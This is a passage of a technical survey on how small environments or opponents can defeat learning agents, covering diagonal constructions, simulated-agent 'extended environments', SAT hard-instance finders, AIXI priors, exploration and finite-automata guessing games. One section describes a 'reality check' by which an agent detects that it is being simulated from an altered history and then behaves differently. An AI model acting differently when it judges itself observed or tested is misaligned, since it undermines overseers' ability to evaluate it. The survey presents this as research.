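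Random guessing can raise the agent's score on its worst sequence from zero to about one half. That is still a heavy defeat, since the sequence is deterministic. Guessing also lowers the agent's score on easy sequences, because an agent that flips a coin in every round is right only half the time even when the environment prints only 1s.

The coin flips must also come from outside the agent's program. If the agent uses a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed, the seed is part of the program, and the construction copies it too. Hibbard notes that even an opponent that doesn't have the program will defeat pseudorandom choices if it has a large enough advantage in computing resources.

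Probabilistic forecasts have the same problem. Legg credits Philip Dawid with pointing out in 1985 that every statistical forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequences. For instance, a system might forecast a 70% chance of rain on many days, but it rains on far fewer than 70% of them.

### An arms race between simulators

Legg's sequences don't depend on the player's guesses. In Hibbard's version of the guessing game, the picker sees past guesses and can react to them. Hibbard's guesser, which copies the first picker program that fits the record so far, still learns to predict every picker within its time limit. The same program with its output reversed, used as a picker, eventually avoids being predicted by any guesser within that limit. Both strategies work because, past a certain round, each wrong program that the search tries before the true opponent's can cause at most one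 more mistake before it is ruled out.

Hibbard interprets this as an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate all possible opponents always wins. No program stays ahead permanently, because the winner uses more time than its opponents are allowed. If the opponents' time limit is raised enough to include the winner, there is another program that beats it.

These programs are far too slow to run, so Hibbard also tested simple players that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. The players usually started with tables of equal size, and after each round the software resized the tables according to who had won. It also inserted occasional random choices so that results would vary between runs. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the table space and kept it, but when random choices were frequent enough, neither player could keep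 it all.

The experiments are consistent with an arms race, but their rules favour a runaway result because the winner of a round gets a larger table for the next. Even a small advantage from table size could produce the outcome. The experiments are better evidence that such a contest is unstable than of how much a given amount of extra memory helps.

### Environments that receive the agent as an input

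An environment that contains an agent's program can't have a description much shorter than the agent's. This limit doesn't apply if the environment is given the agent to run. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) call such environments "extended environments" in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary environment computes its next observation and reward from the history so far. An extended environment can also run the agent, so it can base rewards on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

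With this access, a few lines of code are enough to run a copy of any deterministic agent on the history so far and output the opposite of its guess. The same code makes every deterministic agent wrong in every round, however long the agent's program is. An agent that guesses by flipping a fair coin is right half the time, as long as the copy's flips are independent of its own. An agent can't win by containing the environment's program, because the environment's output depends on which agent is playing.

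Alexander and colleagues' Tempting Button is a less direct example. Each turn, the agent is in a room that has a 25% chance of containing a button. If there is a button, the agent earns +1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward for that turn. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to determine what it would do after the same history if the room had a button. The agent gets −1 if the copy would push and +1 if it would not.

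An agent that always pushes earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and one that never pushes earns 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. Pushing a visible button always brings an immediate gain and doesn't reduce later rewards, but a policy of never pushing earns one point more per turn than a policy of always pushing.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard reinforcement-learning agents for 100,000 steps on each of five random seeds. Q is a basic learner that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and DQN does this with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If an agent pushes a visible button with probability q, its average reward is 0.5 − q, so its score also shows roughly how often it pushed.

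| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Always push | −0.5 | 100% |
| Q | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |
| Never push | +0.5 | 0% |

All four did much worse than a one-line program that never pushes. These agents learn by linking rewards to the situations and actions that came before them. When they see a button, pushing pays two points more than not pushing. When there is no button, nothing they do changes the reward, so they get no sign that the reward depends on how they would treat a button. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent would have to reason about its own hypothetical behaviour to discover the rule. But the one-line program scores well without any such reasoning.

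To run these games, the software gives the environment the code for making untrained copies of the agent. The environment keeps one copy and trains it alongside the real agent, changing the copy's inputs where the game requires it. This only works if two copies with the same training always act alike. Agents that use random numbers can meet this condition by reading them from a shared list, but then the environment's copy makes the same choices as the agent, so randomness no longer protects the agent.

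Some extended environments take much more computation to run. In Reverse History, the agent earns a reward for acting as it would if the history so far had happened in reverse order. Each turn adds a new event to the start of the reversed history, so the environment must train a new copy of the agent from scratch every time. Over 1,000 turns, this takes about 500,000 training steps.

An agent can sometimes defend itself by changing how its copies behave. Alexander and colleagues propose a "reality check", in which the agent looks through the history for past actions it would not have taken and, if it finds one, repeats its first action from then on. It never finds one in real play, so in ordinary environments the modified agent behaves exactly like the original. But copies that receive an altered history often get stuck repeating their first action, which makes the environment's rewards easier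 to predict.

Alexander and colleagues tested the reality check on DQN and PPO in two games based on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. One game penalized the agent for acting differently than it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The other penalized it for acting differently than a copy that learned at half its speed. The reality check significantly improved both agents' scores in both games. It would not help in Tempting Button, where the environment changes only the latest observation and leaves the record of past actions accurate.

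### Finding formulas that a solver gets wrong

In the guessing game, the environment sets the right answer, so it can make any guess wrong by choosing the opposite. This does not work for an agent that answers mathematical questions, so the environment has to find a question that the agent gets wrong.

Researchers have solved this problem for SAT, the task of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is satisfiable because it is true when x is true and y is false. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program correctly decides satisfiability for every formula.

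Suppose someone claims to have a fast program that solves SAT. *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) shows how to use the program's code to produce at most three formulas, at least one of which it gets wrong. The first step is to turn the solver into a program that searches for a satisfying assignment. Whenever the solver accepts a formula, the search program sets the next variable to false and then to true, and runs the solver on both versions. If the solver rejects both, its three answers cannot all be right. Otherwise the search continues with a version that the solver accepts. When every variable is set, the search program reports success only if the assignment works. If it doesn't, the solver was wrong about the last formula.

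The next step is to write a formula φ that means "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which the search program finds no assignment". This is possible because the solver is fast, so a formula of reasonable length can describe its whole computation. Suppose n is a length at which the search program does fail, which makes φ satisfiable. Running the search program on φ then has three possible outcomes:

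- The solver contradicts itself along the way, which gives up to three formulas that include an error.
- The solver says that φ is unsatisfiable. It is wrong about φ.
- The search finds an assignment for φ. This assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x on which the search program fails. Running the search program on x must then expose a contradiction, or the solver simply rejects x, which is an error.

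If the solver takes n^a steps on a formula of length n, the procedure takes n^(d·a²) steps, where d is a constant. The a² appears because φ is at least about n^a long, and the solver takes about (n^a)^a steps on an input of that length. Even if d were 1, the procedure would take about a trillion steps for a solver that took a million steps on formulas of length 1,000. Finding the error thus takes much longer than the solver spends on formulas of length n, though both times are polynomial.

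Gutfreund and colleagues assume that P is not equal to NP, which guarantees that every polynomial-time SAT solver makes mistakes at infinitely many input lengths. They note that the method also works without this assumption for any polynomial-time solver that fails to solve SAT.

A similar result holds for solvers that use random choices, assuming that NP differs from RP, the class of problems that fast randomized programs can solve with one-sided error. If one of the formulas is picked at random, the solver often gets it wrong. In *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, Vereshchagin raised the guaranteed error rate from almost one sixth to almost one third, assuming that no fast randomized program solves SAT with a small chance of error.

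The original procedure does not identify which of its formulas the solver gets wrong. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, improved it to produce one formula and a satisfying assignment for it, so anyone can confirm the solver's error. They call the procedure a "dreambreaker". For deterministic solvers, it again requires P ≠ NP, runs in time polynomial in the solver's running time, and succeeds for infinitely many lengths.

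The dreambreaker uses a sequence of formulas Φ, each of which means "the solver fails to find an assignment for some satisfiable formula within a certain range of lengths". If the solver keeps finding assignments for these, each assignment gives a formula the solver fails on and a solution to that formula. Otherwise, from some length on, the solver fails on every satisfiable Φ, and each failure makes a longer Φ satisfiable. The dreambreaker can then start with a long Φ, use a shorter Φ as an example of the failure it describes, and repeat this until it reaches a Φ short enough to solve by trying every assignment. It uses that solution to construct one for the next longer Φ, and continues until it has solved the Φ it started with.

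Bogdanov and colleagues also built a single sampler that defeats every solver that runs within a fixed polynomial time limit. It combines more and more solvers into one program, which tries each in turn, and applies the dreambreaker to the combination. The result assumes that no fast randomized program solves SAT with a small chance of error. The sampler takes longer than the solvers it beats, whereas in cryptography the person who sets the problem normally needs less time than the person trying to break it. A fast sampler of solved problems that defeated all polynomial-time solvers would provide a one-way function. Gutfreund and colleagues say that deriving one from an assumption like P ≠ NP is perhaps the "holy grail" of the field.

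## How much can an environment of n bits cost an agent that learns?

An agent that only has to predict makes at most about n mistakes in an environment with an n-bit description, provided it has enough computing time. If the agent has to act, it can fail up to 2^n times in an environment of the same length, or miss every reward it could have earned.

### Halving the list of candidates

The limit of n mistakes comes from the halving algorithm, which appears in Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). The agent starts with a list of every environment it considers possible, each a program that prints bits. In each round, it works out which bit each candidate would print next and guesses the most common one. After seeing the true bit, it deletes the candidates that were wrong.

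Whenever the agent makes a mistake, at least half the candidates were wrong too, and removing them cuts the list by half or more. The true environment always stays on the list. If the list starts with 2^n candidates, n mistakes leave only the true one, and the agent makes no more mistakes.

For example, suppose there are eight candidates, which endlessly repeat the blocks 0, 1, 01, 10, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001. The true sequence is 1111…, and the agent guesses 0 when the candidates are evenly split:

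| Round | Candidates left | Giving 0 | Giving 1 | Guess | True bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After three mistakes, the agent is always right. No deterministic agent can guarantee fewer mistakes on this list. The eight sequences begin with all eight three-bit patterns, so whatever the agent's first three guesses are, one of the sequences makes all three wrong.

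Other lists of eight candidates are easier. Suppose candidate k prints a 1 in round k and 0 in every other round. The halving agent then makes at most one mistake, because most candidates give 0 until the 1 appears. But an agent that copies the first candidate left on the list, as Hibbard's guesser does, can make seven mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of a list is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) explains that this number is at most log₂ of the number of candidates, because the halving algorithm never makes more mistakes than that.

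The argument also covers pickers that react to the agent's guesses. The agent knows its own past guesses, so it can still work out what each candidate program would pick next. A deterministic picker with an n-bit program can therefore win only about n rounds of the guessing game against a halving agent.

Because some programs run forever without printing another bit, the agent also needs a time limit per bit. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so the agent makes at most n mistakes against any of them that prints every bit within the limit. The diagonal construction can still defeat this agent with a program much shorter than n bits, but that program has to run every candidate before printing each bit, which takes longer than the limit allows.

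### Solomonoff's weighted mixture

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction needs no time limit or fixed n, and it covers environments that use random bits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the main result and a short derivation of a simple case. The agent gives each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Let ξ(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x. After seeing x, the agent predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability ξ(x0)/ξ(x), where x0 is x followed by a 0.

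Suppose first that the environment is a deterministic sequence with description length K. Its shortest program has weight 2^(−K), so ξ never falls below 2^(−K) on the true sequence. But ξ is also at most the product of the probabilities the agent has given to the true bits so far. If the agent always guesses the likelier bit, it makes a mistake only when it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the product. The agent therefore makes at most K mistakes.

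If the environment is random, let μ be its rule for the probability of each next bit. Solomonoff's bound is, up to a constant that depends on the programming language,

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

Here μₜ is the true probability that bit t is 0, given the bits before it, and ξₜ is the agent's probability for the same event. E is the average over all sequences the environment might produce, Σ sums over all rounds, without end, and K(μ) is the environment's description length. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, an environment of 1,000 bits allows a total squared error of at most about 347. The agent's probabilities must therefore converge to the true ones.

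The agent still makes mistakes when the environment is random, but few more than it has to. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time and K(μ) is 100 bits. A predictor that is given μ always predicts heads and is wrong about 300,000 times in a million tosses. Another of Hutter's bounds limits the agent's expected number of extra mistakes to about 9,300, less than 1% of the tosses.

### The price in computing time

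The halving algorithm has to run every candidate. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists this as one of its two main disadvantages; the other is that it works only for finite lists. There are about 2.3 × 10^18 programs of up to 60 bits, so a computer that ran a billion of them per second would need 73 years for each guess. Solomonoff's mixture is worse, because no program can compute ξ exactly.

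The same problem affects AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under such a mixture. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable version meant to do at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per round, but AIXItl takes about t·2^l steps per round. Some families of environments have structure that allows much faster learning, but if one-way functions exist, other families have no such structure.

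### Learning from a source with limited computing power

An agent may need much less computation if its environment is also limited. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study a learner that receives random questions with their correct answers and must then answer new questions from the same source. Each question is a string of n bits (n is now the length of a question, not of the environment), and each answer is 0 or 1. They measure the source by s, the number of logic gates in a circuit that turns coin flips into questions. A bound on s limits both the source's computing time and its description length, which is about s log s bits.

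Their main tool is the evasive set, a large set of questions that every source of size s almost always misses, apart from a short list the source could have stored. To show that one exists, they pick a set H at random, including each string with a small probability. Any given source is very unlikely to hit H often outside its short list, and there are few enough circuits of size s that some choice of H evades them all.

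In the learning task, the answer to every question outside H is 0, while the answers inside H can follow any pattern. If H has 2^(n/2) members and an unrestricted source draws questions uniformly from it, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. For n = 100, the learner would then need on the order of 10^15 examples. If the source has size s, a simple learner that memorizes the examples and answers 0 to everything else needs only about (s log s)/ε² examples to keep its error rate near ε.

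The change from easy to hard can be very sharp. For any s, Blanc and colleagues construct a task that takes a polynomial number of examples if the source has at most s gates, but an exponential number for some sources of about s·n·log s gates. They build H from a short seed, and the larger source has enough gates to run the procedure that generates H, so it can produce members of H. The larger source can still be much bigger than the smaller one, with about 1,300 times as many gates when n = 100 and s = 10,000, ignoring constants.

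They prove a similar result for an adversary that chooses each question after seeing the learner's previous answer. An adversary with unlimited computing power can force any learner to make at least 2^n/2 mistakes. But a learner with about n·s·log s bits of memory makes only about s log s mistakes against an adversary of size s. This learner stores each question whose answer turned out to be 1 and answers 0 to any question it hasn't stored.

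Because the learner and the adversary are both deterministic, the set T of questions that a given adversary ever answers with 1 against this learner is fixed. The rules allow an answer of 1 only for strings in H, so H must contain all of T. If H includes each string independently with probability one half, this happens with probability 2^(−|T|), where |T| is the size of T. There are so few circuits of size s that, for most choices of H, none of them can follow the rules and have a T much larger than s log s. The learner makes one mistake on each member of T, the first time it comes up.

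The halving algorithm would make about as many mistakes as Blanc and colleagues' learner, because there are only about 2^(s log s) such adversaries, ignoring constants in the exponent. Their learner's advantage is that it runs in polynomial time. But it needs more memory than the adversary has gates, so it isn't an example of a small learner beating a large environment.

An adversary whose size is s log s times a polynomial in n can force 2^n/4 mistakes in a version of the task built for s. It goes through all the questions in order and checks whether each is in H. It gives the opposite of the learner's answer if the question is in H, and 0 otherwise.

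These tasks are artificial, and the answers inside H can be far too complicated for any small circuit to compute. For tasks whose answers are quick to compute, Blanc and colleagues' separation between limited and unlimited sources relies on the unproved assumptions that one-way functions exist and that some evasive sets have an efficient test for membership. Proving the second assumption would also prove that P is not equal to NP.

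### A lock with an n-bit code

An agent that predicts a bit wrongly learns the right answer, but an agent that takes a wrong action may learn only that the action was wrong. For example, a combination lock with a 20-bit code has 1,048,576 possible codes, and each failed attempt rules out just one. If the code is random, an agent that never repeats an attempt needs about 524,000 attempts on average and over a million in the worst case. The first failure provides only about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information about the code.

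No amount of memory or computing time helps the agent, because it has nothing from which to deduce the code. The lock's program is little more than 20 bits long, but it defeats any agent without the code, since an agent with the code opens the lock at once.

Hutter uses a similar example to show that description length K(μ) alone gives no useful bound for agents that act. One action out of N earns a reward of 1 in every round, and all the others earn 0. For any deterministic agent, some choice of the rewarded action makes it fail at least N − 1 times, which is roughly 2^K(μ).

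The number of errors an agent makes depends on what the environment reveals. Suppose the lock clicks or stays silent after each bit of the code, and lets the agent change a wrong bit before going on. The agent then makes at most 20 errors, although this lock's program is about as long as the silent lock's. Hutter points out that even a bound like 2^K(μ) can become useful once the agent has learned enough about its surroundings. If the agent finds the code on a scrap of paper, describing the lock takes only a few more bits, so the bound on its later errors is small.

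An agent can also use optimism to narrow down a finite list of environments, by acting as though it were in the candidate where it could earn the most reward and deleting candidates that its observations contradict. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually acts as well as possible from the position it is in, though that position may already be a bad one by then. For deterministic environments, they also bound the number of rounds in which the agent falls short of this by more than a chosen amount.

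### Traps

Hutter's HeavenHell example has only two possible environments. In one, choosing 0 in the first round earns a reward of 1 in every round forever, and choosing 1 earns nothing forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Later actions don't affect the reward, and the agent has no way to know in advance which environment it is in.

A deterministic agent loses all the possible reward in one of the two environments, whichever action it chooses. An agent that flips a coin gets half the possible reward on average in both. The environments differ by a single bit, but the loss grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. A prediction agent in the same position would make one mistake and then know which environment it was in.

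Hutter suggests that counting wrong decisions would be fairer than counting lost rewards, since an agent can't avoid a mistake it has no information about. By that measure, the agent in HeavenHell makes one error.

An agent can also lose by avoiding a trap that does not exist. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how this can happen to AIXI. The weights in its mixture depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a constant number of mistakes for a predictor, but it can permanently change how AIXI acts.

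Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.1 per round and lever B gives 1. Leike and Hutter's construction can produce a language in which AIXI assigns about 95% probability to a world where A works normally but pulling B once ends all rewards permanently. Every reward from A is just as likely in that world as in an ordinary one, so these rewards never weaken AIXI's belief that pulling B would be disastrous. It keeps pulling A as long as it expects A to yield more than 0.05 per round. An environment with only two levers can therefore defeat AIXI, even though AIXI has unlimited computing power.

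One could reply that such a language is unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by weighting languages according to how easily they can simulate each other, but the weights he was looking for do not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference language leaves open which reference to use. It also doesn't rule out the problem, because in the lever example, programs from the ordinary language become only about five bits longer.

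A weaker standard is Pareto optimality: an agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not settle the matter, because Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal. Given an agent and any rival, they take a history after which the two choose different actions. The agent does better than the rival in an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever after the agent's action and 0 forever after the rival's.

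### How much to explore

An agent that occasionally tries both levers would soon discover that B is better. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether some agent can learn to act optimally in every computable deterministic environment by exploring like this. They measure the gap between the agent's future reward and the most that any agent could get from the same position, giving less weight to later rewards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. An agent stuck in hell counts as optimal, because no other action would improve its position.

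They prove that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, assuming that a program can compute the weights on future rewards. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. An agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". Let T be a round after which it never plays such a run again. A second environment is identical until round T, but from then on a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never plays a long enough run, so it never discovers this reward. If each round's reward counts 1% less than the one before, a run of 29 rounds is enough, and unlocking the reward is worth about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for always playing "up".

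The second environment only has to store the number T, not a copy of the agent. If T is around a million, that takes about 20 bits. A very short program can therefore defeat an agent of any size that stops exploring early enough.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Their proof uses diagonalization to construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent would take. For some ways of weighting future rewards, no deterministic agent, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. For example, an agent that at round t gives weight to roughly the next t rounds would have to keep exploring for stretches that long, which would take up too much of its time.

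With the usual constant discount rate, however, they construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. It acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits its history. At round t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions about log t rounds long. The bursts become rarer but keep occurring, and they get longer, so the agent eventually tries any finite sequence of actions that could prove it wrong. This agent is not computable either.

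Lattimore and Hutter suggest several reasons not to be too discouraged. Making random choices might help the agent. The diagonal environment is about as complex as the agent it defeats, and the world generally doesn't seem to be designed against any one agent, though an opponent that learns could start an arms race. In practice, people also care more about how an agent performs in the near term than in the limit.

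The earlier impossibility proof applies only to deterministic agents, and randomness does help. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, if it does not keep becoming more far-sighted. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The total information it can expect to gain is finite, so its chance of exploring shrinks to zero, but it can still explore infinitely often. Like AIXI, it relies on an incomputable mixture.

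In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), the same researchers prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can no longer do anything dangerous has usually lost much of its power to act.

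The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because the mentor may be far from optimal.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the idea to environments with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave. The agent asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. Over T rounds, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero. This avoids the HeavenHell problem because the mentor supplies the missing bit.

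The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If d numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 32,000 when d = 1, but more than 530,000 when d = 10.

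## How much larger must an opponent be to outguess a small machine?

In the guessing game, an opponent needs about 2^k states to predict almost every move of a machine with k states. A polynomially larger opponent, with k^2 or even k^10 states, gains almost nothing when k is large. Both results measure size by the number of states, which reflects working memory but not program length. Each random bit a player uses adds at most half a mistake, on average, for an opponent with unlimited computing time.

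### Choosing a machine at random

The picker is a finite automaton with k states, and the guesser is one with m states. Before play starts, each player chooses a machine of the permitted size and can use any amount of randomness to do so. Both machines then run deterministically, so the pair eventually enters a loop. A player's score is the share of rounds they win in that loop.

The random choice matters because a guesser that knows the picker can copy it and win every round with no more states than the picker has. If each player knows only the odds with which the other chooses, the guesser can guarantee a certain average score, and the picker can keep it from scoring higher. Game theorists call this score the value of the game. For two large machines of the same size, it is close to one half.

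### A larger opponent that gains nothing

Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991) proves that the value stays close to one half as k grows, if m is at least k and log m grows more slowly than k. Any polynomial in k grows slowly enough. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a short proof.

The picker's designer flips k coins and writes the results into the machine as a table. The machine plays them over and over, ignoring the guesses. Suppose the guesser starts a cycle in a particular state. Each guess in that cycle depends only on that state and the bits that have come up since, so it has an even chance of being right, whatever happened earlier in the cycle. By a standard bound on coin flips, the chance that more than a fraction ½ + ε of the k guesses are right is at most e^(−2ε²k).

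After the first cycle, the guesser may have learned something about the table, but it can store what it learned only in its state, and it has only m states. The chance that at least one of these states leads to a score above ½ + ε over a cycle is at most m·e^(−2ε²k). With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 2 × 10^−22. Even if the guesser has 10^16 states, the fourth power of k, fewer than two tables in a million would let it guess more than 55% right over a cycle.

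If the guesser is much smaller than the picker, the picker's designer does not need to keep the table secret. Neyman shows that when m log m is small compared with k, a single well-chosen, fixed table keeps every m-state guesser's success rate close to one half, because there are so few guessers of that size.

### Guessing a whole cycle

A large enough guesser can win almost every round. Ben-Porath builds a deterministic guesser that goes through a list of all k-state pickers. It plays perfectly against the first picker until the opponent makes a move that picker would not make, then switches to the next one consistent with all the moves so far. For the guessing game, this requires k^(2k+2)·2^k states, or about 10^25 when k = 10.

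Most of those states are unnecessary. To keep winning, a guesser only needs information about how the picker moves after correct guesses, because the picker's moves after wrong guesses no longer matter. Neyman uses this to build a guesser with roughly k²·2^k states.

The guesser's states form blocks, each of which holds k random guesses and a random return point. The guesser plays through a block and moves to the next one after its first mistake. With probability 2^−k, all k guesses in a block are right. The picker has then passed through k + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so its latest state must be the same as an earlier one. If the return point takes the guesser back to where it was at that earlier time, both machines are in the same states as before, so they repeat the same moves forever and the guesser is right every time.

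The return point is correct with probability at least 1/k, so each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(k·2^k). For k = 10, that is one in 10,240. A guesser with 51,200 blocks of ten states has less than a 1% chance of failing to find a winning loop. It has 512,000 states in total, far fewer than 10^25.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, uses a counting argument to show that a deterministic guesser needs at least roughly 2^k states to eventually predict every k-state picker. Consider pickers that repeat a fixed pattern of k moves. Against each, the guesser must end up in a loop of states that outputs the same pattern. Each state has only one successor after a correct guess, so it can belong to only one such loop, and different patterns need separate loops. For k = 10, there are 99 patterns, treating rotations as the same and leaving out those that repeat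 a shorter block. The guesser therefore needs at least 99 × 10 = 990 states, close to 2^10 = 1,024.

### Partial prediction

A guesser with fewer than 2^k states can still predict some of the moves. Suppose the picker repeats k random bits. When a new cycle starts, the guesser's state can hold at most log₂ m bits of information about the table, so at least k − log₂ m bits of uncertainty remain. The guesser can only resolve this uncertainty by watching the moves. If it is wrong in a share ε of the rounds, the k moves tell it at most k·h(ε) bits that it did not already know, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. It follows that

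log₂ m ≥ k(1 − h(ε)).

The same formula gave the memory needed for an approximate simulator of the echo agent. For a cycle of 1,024 random moves, it sets these limits:

| Guesser's working memory | Largest share of moves it can get right |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 56% |
| 40 bits | 62% |
| 102 bits | 68% |
| 256 bits | 79% |
| 512 bits | 89% |
| 768 bits | 96% |
| 1,024 bits | 100% |

Neyman states in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)* that a guesser can get as close as it likes to these limits for large k, as long as the picker ignores the guesses. The limits stay the same if the guesser can flip coins during play and change its rules over time.

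Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found how many states a guesser needs to predict a k-state picker almost perfectly, even when the picker reacts to the guesses. In the guessing game, the threshold is about 2^k states. If the picker has |I| possible moves and the guesser has |J|, the threshold is about min(|I|, |J|)^k, so in rock-paper-scissors it is about 3^k.

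They also showed that the score does not jump at the threshold. A guesser with 1.999^k states falls short of perfect prediction, but against a random cycle, the formula above allows it to be wrong as rarely as once in about 22,000 rounds.

Tolerating a few mistakes saves many states because it makes a block of random guesses much more likely to succeed. The chance that k random guesses match k given bits exactly is 2^−k. But about 2^(0.08k) strings differ from the given one in at most 1% of places, so the chance of matching at least 99% of the bits is about 2^(−0.92k), and the guesser needs far fewer blocks. Neyman and Spencer count only blocks in which the mistakes are well spread out, because otherwise the guesser might get caught in a short loop that contained most of them.

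### From states to bits

These results are easy to misread because k is the number of states in the picker but roughly the number of bits in the guesser. A picker with 1,024 states needs 10 bits of working memory to keep track of its place in the cycle. A guesser with about 2^1,024 states needs about 1,024 bits, and the factor of k² in Neyman's construction adds another 20. So this guesser needs about a hundred times as much working memory as this picker.

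The difference comes from where each machine keeps the table of moves. The picker's table is part of the fixed rule that turns each state into a move, so it uses no working memory but adds about 1,024 bits to the picker's description length. The guesser's designer does not know the table, so the guesser must learn it during play and hold it in working memory. The guesser therefore needs as much working memory as there is information in the picker's table.

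A picker with 40 bits of working memory could step through a table of 2^40 random bits, which would fill 128 gibibytes of storage. To predict it, a guesser would need about 128 gibibytes of working memory. If size includes everything a machine stores, the two are about equally large, so the 2^k threshold does not show that a picker can avoid being outguessed by an opponent that is much larger in this sense.

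Another example is a player that remembers only the last n rounds and chooses its next move by looking them up in a table whose length is exponential in n. Neyman proves that an opponent with unlimited memory gains almost nothing against such a player for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n. The designer fills the table so that the player steps through a long random sequence. A run of n moves is very unlikely to occur twice in a sequence of that length, so the last n moves are enough to identify the player's place in it.

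A picker that reacts to the guesses can be unpredictable for longer than one that ignores them. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016) shows that a randomly chosen k-state machine can produce at most about k log₂ k bits of unpredictable output when its opponent has two moves. For k = 1,024, this is about 10,000 bits, ten times as many as a repeating table holds. The paper also shows that a machine can reach this limit when its input is a fixed sequence that repeats every C·log k rounds, for some constant C. Neyman's guesser still needs only about k bits of memory, since it doesn't have to learn how the picker reacts to wrong guesses.

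### How long it takes to outguess a machine

Neyman's guesser has enough memory to win, but it can take an extremely long time to find the right block. Against a cycle of 100 random bits, it needs about 10^32 blocks on average. A guesser with unlimited memory can be much faster by taking a majority vote among all the pickers that fit the record. There are about 2^12,700 different pickers with 1,024 states, so this guesser makes at most about 12,700 mistakes.

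In general, the number of mistakes is of order k log k. An opponent with unlimited memory can therefore predict almost every move if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds. Neyman conjectured that the opponent gains almost nothing if the game is much shorter. The result of Gossner and colleagues supports the conjecture but does not prove it, because a picker would have to hold off every possible guesser rather than respond to one fixed input.

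Neyman and Spencer list this as an open problem, along with the exact score of a guesser whose memory is a fixed fraction of k bits. Neyman had conjectured that this score approaches a definite limit for every fraction, with at most one exception, where it might jump. Neyman and Spencer's theorem rules out a jump at the 2^k threshold. The formula in the previous table settles the question for pickers that ignore the guesses, but it still appears to be open for pickers that react to them. It is also unknown how much memory is needed for a particular game whose payoffs make prediction easier to exploit than in the guessing game.

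### The cost of too few random bits

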